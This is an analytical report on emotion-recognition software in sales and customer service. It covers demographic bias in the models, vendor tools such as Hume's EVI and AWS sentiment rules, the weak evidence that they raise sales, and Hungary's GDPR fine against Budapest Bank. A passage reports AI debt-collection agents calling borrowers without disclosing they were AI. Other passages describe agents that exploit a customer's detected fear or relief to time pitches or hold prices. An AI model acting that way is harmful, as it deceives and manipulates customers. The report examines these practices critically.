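The evidence on accents is indirect. *VIBE* (2026) compared what eight audio language models wrote in response to recordings of people with different accents. It used five open-ended tasks, none of which was emotion recognition. Accent had a statistically significant effect on every model in at least one task, which shows that these models respond to how a speaker sounds as well as to what they say.

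Accents also affect transcription. *CO-VADA* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in speech emotion recognition, reviews earlier work in which speech systems did worse on some accents and dialects. The Chinese call-centre staff who used an AI assistant also complained that it transcribed some accents poorly. This evidence does not show how often software misreads the mood of a calm customer with a strong accent. A company with many such customers would have to measure that on its own calls.

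### Older faces

The clearest recent evidence of a group difference concerns older faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five open models on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults, each of whom posed six expressions. Every model scored 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points lower on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31.

The worst failure was on faces with no expression. The two models trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, recognised over 90 per cent of young neutral faces but only about 30 per cent of older ones, and labelled 62 per cent of the older ones sad or angry. Human raters also did worse on older neutral faces, but only by 11 percentage points, compared with about 61 for these models. The other three models, trained on RAF-DB, did better on neutral faces but missed much more of the fear, disgust and anger in older faces.

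Sellers mostly see neutral faces while presenting. Such a model could label a retired customer sad or angry for most of a call in which she quietly listens to an explanation of her pension options.

Other tests found similar results. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three kinds of network on AffectNet, and all three often mistook neutral older faces for sad or angry ones. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, reports that a 2021 test of four commercial systems found their "angry" and "neutral" labels less reliable for older adults. But Wang's study, Gaya-Morey and colleagues' study and the 2021 test all used the same collection of posed older faces, FACES, so they don't establish how large the gap is for people talking on a webcam.

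### Older voices

Evidence on older voices is thinner and contradictory. For *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant that a person secretly controlled. They combined these recordings with earlier ones of older adults in the same situation. Models trained on emotion labels from one age group did no better than chance on the other.

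Models that predicted scales instead of labels stayed above chance. The scales came from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions result from how people judge events. They included how unexpected an event was and how well the person could cope with it. Such scales may suit sales, where a company might care more about whether a customer feels able to handle a contract than about whether she is "anxious". However, the models used video, sound and text together, so the result isn't evidence about voices alone.

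Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, tested voices alone and found that neither age nor language made a significant difference to a speech model's errors. Twelve Danish teenagers and twelve Danes aged 55 to 82 said "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in both Danish and English. The researchers measured how far the model's estimates of valence and arousal fell from the intended emotion. With 12 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only a large difference. The participants were also acting, and a 70-year-old and a teenager may sound more alike when they perform anger than when they are really annoyed.

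### Cultural differences

In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, researchers tested two programs on posed photographs whose expression every human rater had recognised. FaceReader, a commercial program, was right about all 89 photographs of white people but only 85 per cent of the 173 photographs of East Asian people. DeepFace was right about 87 per cent of the photographs of white people and 71 per cent of those of East Asian people.

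The raters all agreed on these photographs, so unclear expressions are unlikely to explain the gap. But the two groups' photographs came from different collections, so differences in lighting or in the instructions given to the people photographed may have contributed. The test also can't separate the effects of culture from those of appearance. The software may handle some facial features badly, or people in the two groups may pose the same emotion slightly differently.

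Posed photographs also cannot show the effect of different customs about which feelings to display. A buyer who has learned to hide disappointment from a supplier may smile at a bad offer, and software that detects the smile correctly would still mislead the seller. Measuring this effect would require studying real negotiations in several countries and asking each buyer how they felt.

### Customers whose expressions are atypical

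None of these audits gives an error rate for autistic people, people who stammer, or people with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis. The groups that wrote to Zoom in 2022 predicted that emotion recognition would discriminate against people with disabilities. This is plausible because several of these conditions change the features that the software measures.

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quieter and flatter, which a model may classify as sadness or boredom. Facial paralysis can stop one corner of the mouth from rising, so a smile detector may miss a smile. Some autistic people look away from the speaker while listening, and software that uses gaze could count this as low engagement. A stammer can lengthen pauses and slow speech, which could affect Uniphore's estimates of hesitation and talking speed. It could also affect Zoom's engagement score,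 which depends partly on how long people take to respond.

Uniphore's software also compares people with their own baseline. This may help with a customer whose voice is always quiet, but it can't detect a smile that her facial muscles don't form.

*CO-VADA* cites research in which speech technology other than emotion recognition did significantly worse for people with disorders such as dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or hard to control. To test emotion recognition for the same problem, researchers would need recordings of people with each condition and those people's own reports of how they felt. Observers' labels would be a poor substitute, because people misread an unusually still face too.

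### Who is in the training data

Part of the problem is that some groups barely appear in the data. In random samples from AffectNet and RAF-DB, Khan and Stinson found that only 4 per cent of people had the darkest skin tones. Borre and colleagues cite a survey of 92 speech datasets, only five of which included people over 65.

*EMO-Debias* (2025) varied the balance between women and men in the training data for speech models. As the data became more unbalanced, accuracy fell and the gap between the sexes grew. This is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of finished products, which differ in many other ways.

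If most of the happy speakers in the training data are women, a model can learn to associate women's voices with happiness, even if the data includes equal numbers of women and men. Lin and colleagues found that such imbalances correlated with the gender gaps in their models' scores, strongly for acted speech and moderately for podcasts. The choice of large speech model they started from made little difference.

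Models may learn similar associations from large image collections. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) analyzed billions of web images and found that men were disproportionately associated with anger and women with happiness. Links between race and emotion were subtle and depended on which model the researchers used. Software labeled the emotions, so some of these associations may come from its bias rather than from the images.

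### Who did the labelling

People who label emotions can be biased. PsyPost's *Study finds Black children are more likely to be misperceived* describes an experiment in which 178 prospective teachers watched short clips of child actors' expressions. The teachers were more likely to mistakenly see anger in Black children than in white children. If people with this bias label training data, a model will probably learn the same mistake.

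Li and colleagues found that labellers who shared a writer's background did slightly better at labelling social media posts. Choosing labellers by background would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

Dorn and colleagues' best models agreed more with outsiders than with speakers of the dialect about anger, joy and disgust. But the outsiders reported less anger than the speakers did, although they saw too much disgust in the tweets rich in dialect. The models' false anger must therefore have come partly from something other than these outsiders' judgments, perhaps from other labellers or from training data in which swearing usually accompanied anger.

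### Real differences in expression

Some groups may be harder for anyone to read. Wang tested this for older people with human raters, who were 8.6 percentage points less accurate on older faces. Older raters did no better than young ones. Wang also trained a simple classifier only on how far points on the face had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. It was 8.3 points less accurate on older faces, and wrinkles can't explain that loss directly because its input included no information about skin texture.

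Older people's posed expressions seem to be somewhat less distinct than younger people's, but this explains only part of the models' errors. The models trained on AffectNet still misclassified more than half of the older faces that at least 90 per cent of raters correctly recognised as neutral.

Wang then left most of each network unchanged and retrained only its last layer, which turns facial measurements into an emotion label. After training on young faces, the new layers did 11 to 21 points worse on older people. After training on 36 older people, the gap was at most about 4 points. The networks had already learned the information needed to recognise older people's expressions, but their last layers used it badly.

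### What corrections cost

Retraining a last layer takes little computing, and a company could try it with recordings of its own customers. But Wang's result is probably better than the company would get, because the training and test photographs came from the same studio collection.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to age groups and expressions with few examples. The table shows macro-F1 before and after this change.

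| Network | Children | Adults | People over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.81 |

Results for older people improved in every case. With ConvNeXt, the gap between adults and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038, with almost no loss for anyone else. With MobileNetV3, by far the smallest network, results for children and adults worsened by about as much as results for older people improved. A network small enough to run on a phone may have less capacity to learn an extra group's expressions without getting worse at the others.

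For speech, Pang and colleagues penalized a model during training whenever it did better on one sex than the other. The results below are for sound alone, and both columns are percentages. Weighted F1 gives common emotions more influence than rare ones, and the gap is an average of four measures.

| Penalty for unequal performance | Weighted F1 | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 5.0 |
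| Fixed, weak | 32.7 | 3.7 |
| Fixed, strong | 29.7 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted during training | 51.4 | 4.3 |

The strong penalty halved the gap but made the model much worse for both sexes. Adjusting the penalty during training avoided this decline and improved the overall score, but removed little of the gap. It also made the model more even in how much of each emotion it detected in women and men, but widened the difference in accuracy between them from 3.1 to 4.4 points. In German, that difference was 9.2 points.

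For text, Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its false anger rate was 2.6 times as high for African American English as for general American English, a slightly smaller disparity than GPT-4o-mini's 2.8 times. Its average F1 was also slightly lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.59.

Balancing the training data by race also has limits. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), researchers varied the share of each race in the training photographs. This had some effect on the scores for that race, but they concluded that balance alone can't remove other biases, such as those of the labellers. If labellers wrongly see anger in Black people's faces, adding more photographs of Black people does little to help.

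Most corrections also require data on who belongs to which group. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used software to estimate the age of everyone in AffectNet, and one of their methods requires the person's age every time it analyses a face. A company that wanted to correct for race in the same way would have to ask customers their race or infer it from their faces, so making the system fairer could also make it more intrusive.

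### False flags, and labels that hide them

A gap in false alarm rates that looks modest as a percentage can mean that one group gets several times as many false flags as another. Suppose software wrongly flags 5 per cent of calm callers in group A as angry and 15 per cent in group B. If 1,000 calm callers from each group ring the company, it flags 50 in group A and 150 in group B, three times as many. A vendor that publishes only the overall false alarm rate of 10 per cent leaves out this difference.

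Now add 50 angry callers to each group, and suppose that the software catches 40 of them in both:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Group B | 40 | 150 | 21% |

The software detects anger equally well in both groups, but a flag on a caller from group B is about half as likely to be correct as a flag on a caller from group A.

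An audit would find this gap only if its labels were correct. Suppose observers label the calls and also hear anger in those same 50 and 150 calm callers. If their other labels also match the software's, it scores 100 per cent for both groups and the audit finds no bias. Training the software to reach equal scores wouldn't help, because the scores are already equal.

Labellers from each group may make fewer of these mistakes, but the Ghent chats and El-Tawil's monologues showed how often observers disagree with the person who had the feeling. A company could instead ask callers from each group how they had felt, then count how many of those who said they were calm had been flagged by the software. With 100 calm callers from each group, it could expect about 5 flags in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that chance could occasionally produce. With 500 from each, it could expect about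 25 and 75, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

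## Sales prompts and voice agents that respond to a customer's mood

The harm from falsely flagging an emotion depends on how the company uses the flag. During a live conversation, a company can act on an emotion signal in two main ways. It can show a human seller a prompt, such as "slow down" or "offer a discount", and let the seller decide whether to follow it. Or it can pass the signal to an AI voice agent, which changes its tone or offer without anyone checking.

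### A prompt on the seller's screen

NICE, a maker of call-centre software, sells a product that advises staff while they talk to customers. According to its manual for administrators, *Real-Time Interaction Guidance*, an administrator assigns each team either 11 behaviours meant to satisfy customers or eight meant to make them buy. The eight include uncovering the customer's needs, overcoming objections, showing empathy and asking for the sale. The administrator also decides which scores count as successful, neutral or in need of improvement, and writes the message that appears when a score drops too low.

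During the call, the software analyses the words of the seller, the customer or both, and moves a gauge for each behaviour. Particular phrases can also trigger a message. NICE's staff guide, *Real-Time Interaction Guidance in MAX*, gives the example of a customer who says "I'm so frustrated" or "I don't understand". The seller then sees a reminder to show empathy and ask effective questions. Administrators can put scripted statements in the message, so it could instead tell the seller to offer 10 per cent off.

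NICE's software can also remind sellers to slow down when they speak too fast, according to NICE's *Agent Assist Applications in Agent*. This reminder doesn't depend on the customer's mood, because the software only has to measure the seller's own speech.

The seller also sees an overall score called "Likelihood to Buy", which supervisors see as a smiley beside the customer's phone number. According to NICE, the score indicates how well the seller is performing and can also indicate how likely the customer is to buy. But all eight behaviours are the seller's, so a seller who follows the script perfectly might get a high score with a customer who has no money.

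NICE's software would analyse only the words of the customer who answered a price with "Okay, that's fine", and they contain no complaint. Software from another company, Cogito, also analyses the voice. MIT News explained that Cogito treated fast speech and interruptions as possible signs of annoyance, and an unusual series of long pauses as possible disapproval or confusion. The call-centre company Verint bought Cogito in October 2024 (Mitchell, 2024, *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*). Verint now uses more than 200 signals from the voice and the words to score the customer's experience on every live call. This customer's slower speech might lower her score whether she is unhappy with the price or just writing it down.

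### A score that decides the offer

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published instructions for a chatbot that gives discounts according to a customer's sentiment. The instructions, *Providing great customer experiences using real-time sentiment analysis with Amazon Connect*, use an invented car rental company as an example. Software classifies what the customer types as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, with a score between 0 and 1. If the score for negative sentiment is above 0.70, the customer goes to a human agent. If it is lower, the chatbot takes 25 per cent off the next rental.

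AWS says the score measures how confident the model is, not how strongly the customer feels. Yet AWS describes the first customer as very upset and the score as "therefore" close to 1. A plainly worded mild complaint could score 0.95 and a furious but sarcastic one 0.60, in which case the system would send the mildly annoyed customer to a person and offer the furious one a discount.

The company doesn't need the score. One customer in the example was overcharged and the other had to queue, and AWS gives the billing problem as a reason for the transfer. A rule that sent every billing dispute to a person would transfer the same customer. Both customers also start by typing that they need to talk to an agent, but the one who had to queue is never connected to one.

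AWS also recommends treating positive sentiment as a chance to sell more, "capitalizing on the customer's receptive mindset". Its manual, *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website*, describes how a company can set rules that respond when a customer's sentiment has stayed negative for some time, or when a voice gets loud. According to the manual, loudness above about 70 decibels may be associated with "excitement or anger", so an excited customer could trigger the same rule as an angry one. If a conversation has no sentiment data, the rules treat it as neutral.

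### A voice agent that responds to tone

Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) conducts the conversation itself. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* lists customer service among its uses and describes two current versions, one for English and one for 11 languages. Google DeepMind licensed Hume AI's technology in January 2026 and agreed to hire its chief executive, Alan Cowen, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Hume AI has continued to offer EVI.

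If EVI had told our customer the price, it would have transcribed her "Okay, that's fine" and measured the tune, rhythm and timbre of her voice. According to Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI*, EVI then ranks 48 expressions by confidence and adds the top three to the transcript. The language model that writes the reply might receive "Okay, that's fine {quite doubtful, slightly disappointed, slightly tired}" (labels made up for this example).

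The company writes a prompt telling the model how to respond to such labels. Hume AI's sample prompt includes instructions to sympathize with a customer who is "quite sad", try to calm one who is "extremely angry" and entertain one who is "very bored". It also includes an instruction to point out mismatches between the customer's words and tone, so EVI might say, "You don't sound sure. Is it the price?" EVI then speaks the reply in a suitable tone, such as an apologetic one for a frustrated customer. When a company connects an outside language model, Hume AI adds its own instructions about responding to emotion unless the company switches them off.

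Like AWS's rule, EVI's labels present confidence as strength of emotion. Hume AI says its confidence score reflects how likely it is that the customer is expressing an emotion, but EVI turns the score into words such as "quite" and "extremely", which people normally use for strength. A language model that receives "extremely angry" will probably respond as if the customer were enraged, when the software may only have given a high confidence score to mild annoyance.

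EVI could also change what it offers according to a customer's mood. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface* says that a company can supply account details and prices and connect the agent to its ordering system. The company could then add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to offer 10 per cent off whenever a customer sounds doubtful, or to stop offering discounts once she sounds pleased. Hume AI doesn't suggest either. Its own examples are explaining something in depth to a doubtful customer and notifying the company when a customer is very frustrated.

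Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires companies to disclose that they are using an AI agent and bans deceptive activity, but it has no specific rule about using emotions to sell. Hume AI also requires commercial users to follow the guidelines of The Hume Initiative, an ethics body whose *Guiding Principles* call for the ongoing informed consent of the people affected. The sample prompt is hard to reconcile with that principle because it tells the model to avoid mentioning the labels. A customer who hears "Would 10 per cent off help?" can't know that her tone of voice prompted the question unless the company told her beforehand that this could happen.

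A human seller can ignore a bad prompt, as most staff at the Chinese power company did with their emotion tags, but EVI will act on a bad label unless the company using it builds in a check.

### Whether it improves sales or service

Cogito's software costs $200,000 a year for 100 staff, according to AWS's marketplace listing, *Cogito Dialog*. There is very little independent evidence that the software increases sales.

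The closest thing to a direct test is a field study at the call centre of two Dutch pension funds, reported in *Half human, half machine* (Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020). For four weeks, 20 employees used a display that showed the customer's current emotion as one of seven emoticons, updated every three seconds, but gave no advice. Another 20 worked without it. The two groups took 2,459 calls and filled in a short questionnaire after each one.

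The software was trained on about 28,000 labels that 30 experienced call-centre workers gave to three-second snippets. Its precision and recall against such labels were both 0.67, so about a third of the emotions it reported did not match the workers' labels.

| Rating by staff | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to influence the customer's mood (1–7) | 3.19 | 4.87 |
| Success in doing so (1–7) | 3.89 | 5.12 |
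| Calls counted as successful from the customer's mood at the start and end | 58% | 67% |
| Stress during the call (1–7) | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Own well-being during the call (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.98 |

Staff with the display tried harder to improve customers' moods and thought they succeeded more often. They were slightly more stressed, but their overall well-being was no different. The reported share of customers who ended the call with a negative emotion was 18.1 per cent when staff had no display and 8.4 per cent when they had one. These are probably percentages of the 700 or so calls that began with a negative emotion. They can't be percentages of all 2,459 calls, because only 129 of those, about 5 per cent, ended negatively.

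The main weakness is that the staff supplied all these ratings, including the customer's mood. Employees who had just watched a smiling emoticon may have been more likely to report that the customer was happy. The researchers had told them not to rely on the display, but acknowledge that they can't rule out this effect. Nobody asked the customers how they felt, and the study didn't measure sales, satisfaction or complaints. With only 20 people in each group, a few skilled employees could also account for some of the difference. The call centre's manager assigned staff at random, but employees could decline to take part.

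The display may also have worked simply as a reminder to pay attention to the customer's mood. A third group that saw random emotions on the display would have shown whether the readings mattered.

Experiments have found that people like emotionally sensitive chatbots, but not that these chatbots are better at solving their problems. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), participants used a customer service chatbot that was either sensitive or insensitive to emotion. They rated the sensitive version as more competent, but two thirds of participants in each group said the chatbot had solved their problem, and sensitivity made no significant difference to how positive their emotions were. Jeffrey Brooks of Hume AI describes a study by two universities in Zurich in which shoppers preferred an empathetic voice assistant built on EVI to a purely practical one, especially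 for emotional purchases, though this preference doesn't show that they would buy more.

Vendors report much larger effects. Verint announced that contact-centre sales at a multinational bank rose by 48 per cent over two months after the bank introduced Verint's coaching software. A new product, a seasonal rise in demand or a change in commission could also have increased sales in that time. Verint credits the rise to staff making the right offer at the right time, which doesn't necessarily involve inferring customers' emotions.

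Verint's *Coaching Bot* describes a company with 1,000 agents that chose 500 to receive prompts and gained 100 extra sales from each. Verint advises companies to identify the agents who need help. If this company did so, some of the gain may have come from agents whose sales had been unusually poor and would have recovered anyway. Verint's most relevant claim is that a health plan's Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company, rose by 16 per cent. Verint attributes the rise to interventions based on live scores of the customer's experience, but this result also lacks a comparison group, so it can't show what caused the rise.

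There is very little direct evidence that acting on inferred emotion increases sales or reduces complaints. A company could test this by randomly choosing whether sellers see the real emotion signal, a random signal or no signal on each call. It should count cancellations and complaints over the following months as well as sales, because customers often regret purchases made under pressure.

### Evidence about emotional messages

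There is stronger evidence that the emotion an agent expresses can affect what people do. This is a separate question, because a company can choose an emotional message without inferring how the listener feels.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments with a debt collection firm, in which AI agents called borrowers without disclosing that they were AI. The agents outperformed human collectors by 49 to 94 per cent when they expressed positive emotions to people who were slightly behind and negative emotions to people who had repeatedly paid late. When the instructions reversed these emotions, the AI did worse than the humans because it followed the instructions so closely.

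These effects are large, but the firm based its instructions on how late the borrower was, which it already knew. The result therefore suggests that ordinary account data can be enough to choose a tone. The experiments also measured debt collection, which is a poor guide to whether customers will choose to buy.

Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes three experiments. In one, 155 people asked a chatbot or a supposed human for help with an item missing from an order. Some got neutral replies, and others got cheerful ones with words such as "delighted" and extra exclamation marks. The researchers concluded that a cheerful chatbot doesn't necessarily make customers happier with the service. In the Ghent chats, too, operators found it much easier to upset customers than to cheer them up.

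### What customers could gain

The best argument for emotion recognition in customer service is that some people need help and don't ask for it. *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* (Fisher, 2026) gives the examples of a bereaved person closing an account, an elderly customer struggling with an energy bill and someone reporting a disputed transaction. Each would benefit from reaching a skilled person quickly instead of working through an automated menu. But they would normally say why they were calling, so the company may not need to infer how they feel.

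| Purpose | What the company can already use | What emotion inference might add |
|---|---|---|
| Calming a dispute | "I'm so frustrated", or a third call about the same fault | Anger that the customer hasn't put into words |
| Passing a distressed caller to a person | A request for a person, or a call about a death or fraud | Distress in the voice of someone who asks for nothing |
| Spotting a vulnerable customer | "I've lost my job", or the same question asked several times | Fear or confusion that the customer is hiding |

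Words and call records are probably the most useful information for calming disputes. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer launches real-time dashboard alerts from conversational analytics* (2026) announced live alerts for supervisors based on keywords, phrases or patterns of sentiment. In AWS's example, the phrase "cancel my account" triggers an alert, and the supervisor then listens to the call and advises the agent by chat. A rule like this can also trigger false alerts, such as when a caller says "I don't want to cancel my account", but a supervisor can see at once why the alert appeared.

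A company can also pass distressed callers to a person without measuring distress, by giving everyone an easy way to reach one. This would help the AWS customer who asked for an agent and got a discount. It takes more staff time, and some companies will want software to decide who needs a person most. Even then, the topic of the call is a reasonable guide, because a caller who reports a theft from her bank account needs quick help whether or not she sounds upset.

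Emotion inference is most needed for spotting hidden vulnerability. A caller who agrees to everything in a frightened voice may be under pressure from someone else in the room, and a transcript would not show the fear. But fear was among the emotions that Dutta and colleagues' system recognised worst. The company could instead ask all customers whether they need extra support or more time to decide. Some vulnerable people will say no, so a signal from the software could still be useful if it led only to such a question, asked privately and kindly. If the signal were mistaken, the customer would lose a few seconds.

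### When the reading is wrong

The harm is greater when a company uses the signal to decide how to treat someone. Fisher imagines a bank customer who has spotted an unfamiliar transaction. She speaks quickly and her voice shakes, so the software labels her "frustrated" and sends her to the team that persuades customers not to leave. She needs the fraud team, and the time spent calming her down gives a thief longer to act.

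A false reading can lead a seller to withhold an offer. Suppose a man calls from a noisy street to ask about upgrading his phone, and raises his voice so that the seller can hear him. Software flags him as angry, and the seller sees a prompt to apologise and avoid selling. The man never hears about a cheaper plan that the seller would have offered a quieter caller. He can't complain because he doesn't know it happened. Since error rates differ between groups, customers in some groups would miss offers more often than others.

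### When the reading is right

A correct reading can also harm the customer. For example, a woman might call to move her late husband's phone contract into her own name and avoid mentioning his death because she wants to get through the call without crying. EVI detects sadness and responds with sympathy, as in the sample prompt. Some people would welcome that, but it takes away her control over whether to discuss her grief with a phone company.

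Anxiety in a customer's voice can also be a sign of money trouble. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer about several models and sounds anxious only when the monthly payments come up. The seller can guess that he is short of money, though he hasn't said so. An honest seller might show him a cheaper car, while another might recommend a longer loan, with a lower monthly payment but more interest in total.

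In the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), Emine Akar argues for a right to "emotional privacy", which would protect people's feelings from unwanted observation and interpretation and include the freedom to hide them. Like Daniel Leufer's objection to Zoom, her argument applies even if the software is accurate.

A mood signal can also help a seller choose when to apply pressure. Cogito's *Know What Customers Are Feeling, No Matter What They’re Saying* describes a large American insurer that compared voice data from 15,000 calls with its sales records. The comparison produced a way to detect "receptivity to a sales pitch" from the voice, though Cogito said it was too early to report results. This could spare uninterested customers a pitch, but a person who calls the day after a burglary may be receptive because she is frightened, and may buy cover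 that she wouldn't want a week later. A seller could exploit her fear even if the software doesn't identify it, because software trained on sales records only has to detect which voices tend to precede a sale.

The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* similarly warns that such systems could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but not every sales pitch timed to a customer's mood.

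The price itself may depend on the emotion the software detects. Suppose a homeowner has set aside £1,200 for a boiler part, and the seller, who would accept £800, asks for £900. The homeowner says "okay" neutrally, but software detects relief in her voice. The seller now knows there is no need to go lower, so the homeowner may pay up to £100 more than she would have otherwise. Human sellers have always listened for relief, but software could check for it on every call and pass the result to an agent that uses it every time.

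In Amazon's car rental example, the price would also depend on the customer's mood, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose two customers wait in the same queue. One complains and gets 25 per cent off, which is $50 on a $200 rental. The other mentions the queue so politely that the software classifies her as neutral, and she pays full price.

### Scores that outlast the call

Software can store a record of how a customer sounded. EVI returns a transcript with measures of expression attached to each sentence, and Hume AI provides tools to retrieve past chats and resume a conversation with its earlier context. Zoom's sales software lets sellers track a client's sentiment from one conversation to the next.

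Keeping a record of a customer's mood can be useful if it says that she was upset about a late delivery and the next seller apologises. It becomes a problem when the record keeps the score without the reason for it. Suppose a woman's car breaks down the week she starts a new job, and she buys a replacement in a hurry. Three years later she returns to the same dealer with plenty of time to bargain, but the seller sees "anxious, accepted first price" and opens with a high figure.

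Mistakes also build up in a customer's record. If software wrongly flags 10 per cent of calm callers as angry and its errors are independent, a calm customer who calls five times has about a 41 per cent chance of being wrongly recorded as angry at least once. This would be harder for her to correct than a wrong address, because she would struggle to prove that she wasn't angry on a past call.

### Customers who hide their feelings

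People who know that software is analysing them may fake their emotions. Akar predicts that "customers may smile for discounts". Under the car rental company's rule, complaining would work better than smiling. Once enough customers learned this, the company would be giving discounts to people who faked complaints and charging honest people more.

Others would hide what they feel. A couple viewing a kitchen on a video call might keep their faces blank so that the seller can't tell which model they love. They might do this with a human seller too, but software can examine every moment of a recorded call, so they can't relax. Hiding their reactions also makes it harder for the seller to help them find what they like. The company then gets signals mostly from people who don't know about the analysis or are bad at hiding their feelings.

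### What people think of it

Few surveys ask customers about emotion analysis on sales calls. Fisher mentions a survey of 395 American adults, but it was about emotion analysis at work. Workers worried about their privacy and autonomy, psychological harm, and how the surveillance would affect their performance. Customers may share some of these concerns, but most don't depend on the company for their income and can usually hang up. The survey is more relevant to the sellers on the same recording. In the marketplace listing for Cogito's software, one reviewer liked its live cues but said it could feel intrusive to some staff.

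The experiments with empathetic assistants suggest that people often enjoy sympathetic replies, but they may still object on learning that the company measured their voices to produce them, or kept the measurements. Fisher expects customers to accept AI that helps solve their problem more readily than hidden analysis of their mood. This is plausible, but a company would have to ask its own customers to find out. The question should describe the actual use, because "we analyse your voice to improve our service" and "we analyse your voice to decide whether to offer you a discount" would probably get very different answers.

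Vendors disagree about how far to go. Ehlen of Uniphore told Raconteur that some people find AI "somewhat creepy", but expected them to become more comfortable as it spread. Aggarwal of Sybill advised against using his company's software where one side has power over the other, such as in a job interview, because the candidate couldn't refuse. Some customers are in a similar position, such as a tenant who needs her energy supplier to give her more time to pay and may not feel able to object to the analysis. A company choosing between software suppliers can object and buy elsewhere.

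## The Budapest Bank decision under European data protection law

For more than three years, Budapest Bank used software to guess how callers felt. The callers didn't know about this, so they couldn't object. On 8 February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This EU law applies to any information about an identifiable person, including typed messages, voices and faces, so it also covers products that analyse only a transcript.

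### What the bank did with recorded calls

The authority learned of the software during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published the Hungarian authority's English summary as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

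The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Selected employees chose whom to call back, and customer service tried to find out what was wrong. According to *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, the software also measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech.

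The system stored the results with the recording for 45 days. A customer who called once a week would have had six or seven scored calls stored at any time.

This was a fairly mild use of emotion recognition. The software didn't change anyone's price, an employee made the final choice, and a customer near the top of the list got a call that might have solved her problem. The authority still found that the bank had infringed 11 provisions of the GDPR.

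The bank argued that the software stored no identifiable personal data. According to Lewis Silkin, the authority disagreed because each call had a unique number that the bank could link to a customer. The bank's argument would be even weaker for most sales software, which shows the mood score next to the customer's name.

### Legal basis and the failed balancing test

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, and only consent and legitimate interest could plausibly cover inferring customers' emotions in sales conversations. Three of the others (a legal obligation, someone's vital interests and a public task) have little to do with selling. The fourth covers what a company must do to perform a contract, but a bank can provide an account without knowing the customer's emotions.

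A company can rely on legitimate interest to use personal data without asking for consent if it has a real interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. Budapest Bank said it wanted to keep its customers and make its internal operations more efficient.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, the bank's written test established that the analysis was necessary for the bank's purposes, but left out proportionality and customers' interests. The authority added that a company can't use legitimate interest as a "last resort" when no other legal basis fits. CEE Legal Matters' *What can we learn from the annual report of the Hungarian DPA* reports that the authority also checks whether a company did the test before it started processing, and that having the document isn't enough.

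The software's poor accuracy also counted against the bank in the balancing test. The authority found it poor at predicting customers' emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022). Software that can't reliably find dissatisfied customers does little for a company's interest in finding them, while everyone who calls still loses some privacy. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, but the authority's summary doesn't list a breach of that principle.

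Better software might not have changed the decision. DLA Piper reports that the authority would accept this kind of analysis only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as some medical treatment. The bank could also have found unhappy customers more simply, by asking callers to rate the service before they hung up. Some wouldn't have answered, but those who did would have given their own opinion, and the bank wouldn't have had to analyse anyone's voice.

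### Purpose limitation

A company may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not then use it for an incompatible one. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data is, what the people it describes would expect and how the new use could affect them.

Budapest Bank's privacy notice listed quality assurance and complaint prevention as its purposes. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank also used the results to rate its staff's work and handle calls more efficiently. The bank didn't separate these uses in the notice or in the balancing test. They need separate treatment because they affect people differently. A dissatisfied customer may welcome a call back, but she gains little if the same recording lowers an employee's rating.

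Sales software makes this mistake easy, because one recording can supply a seller's prompts, a manager's ratings, a forecast of the customer's next purchase and training data for the vendor. A company would have to justify each use, and it might well be able to justify prompting the seller but not training the vendor's software.

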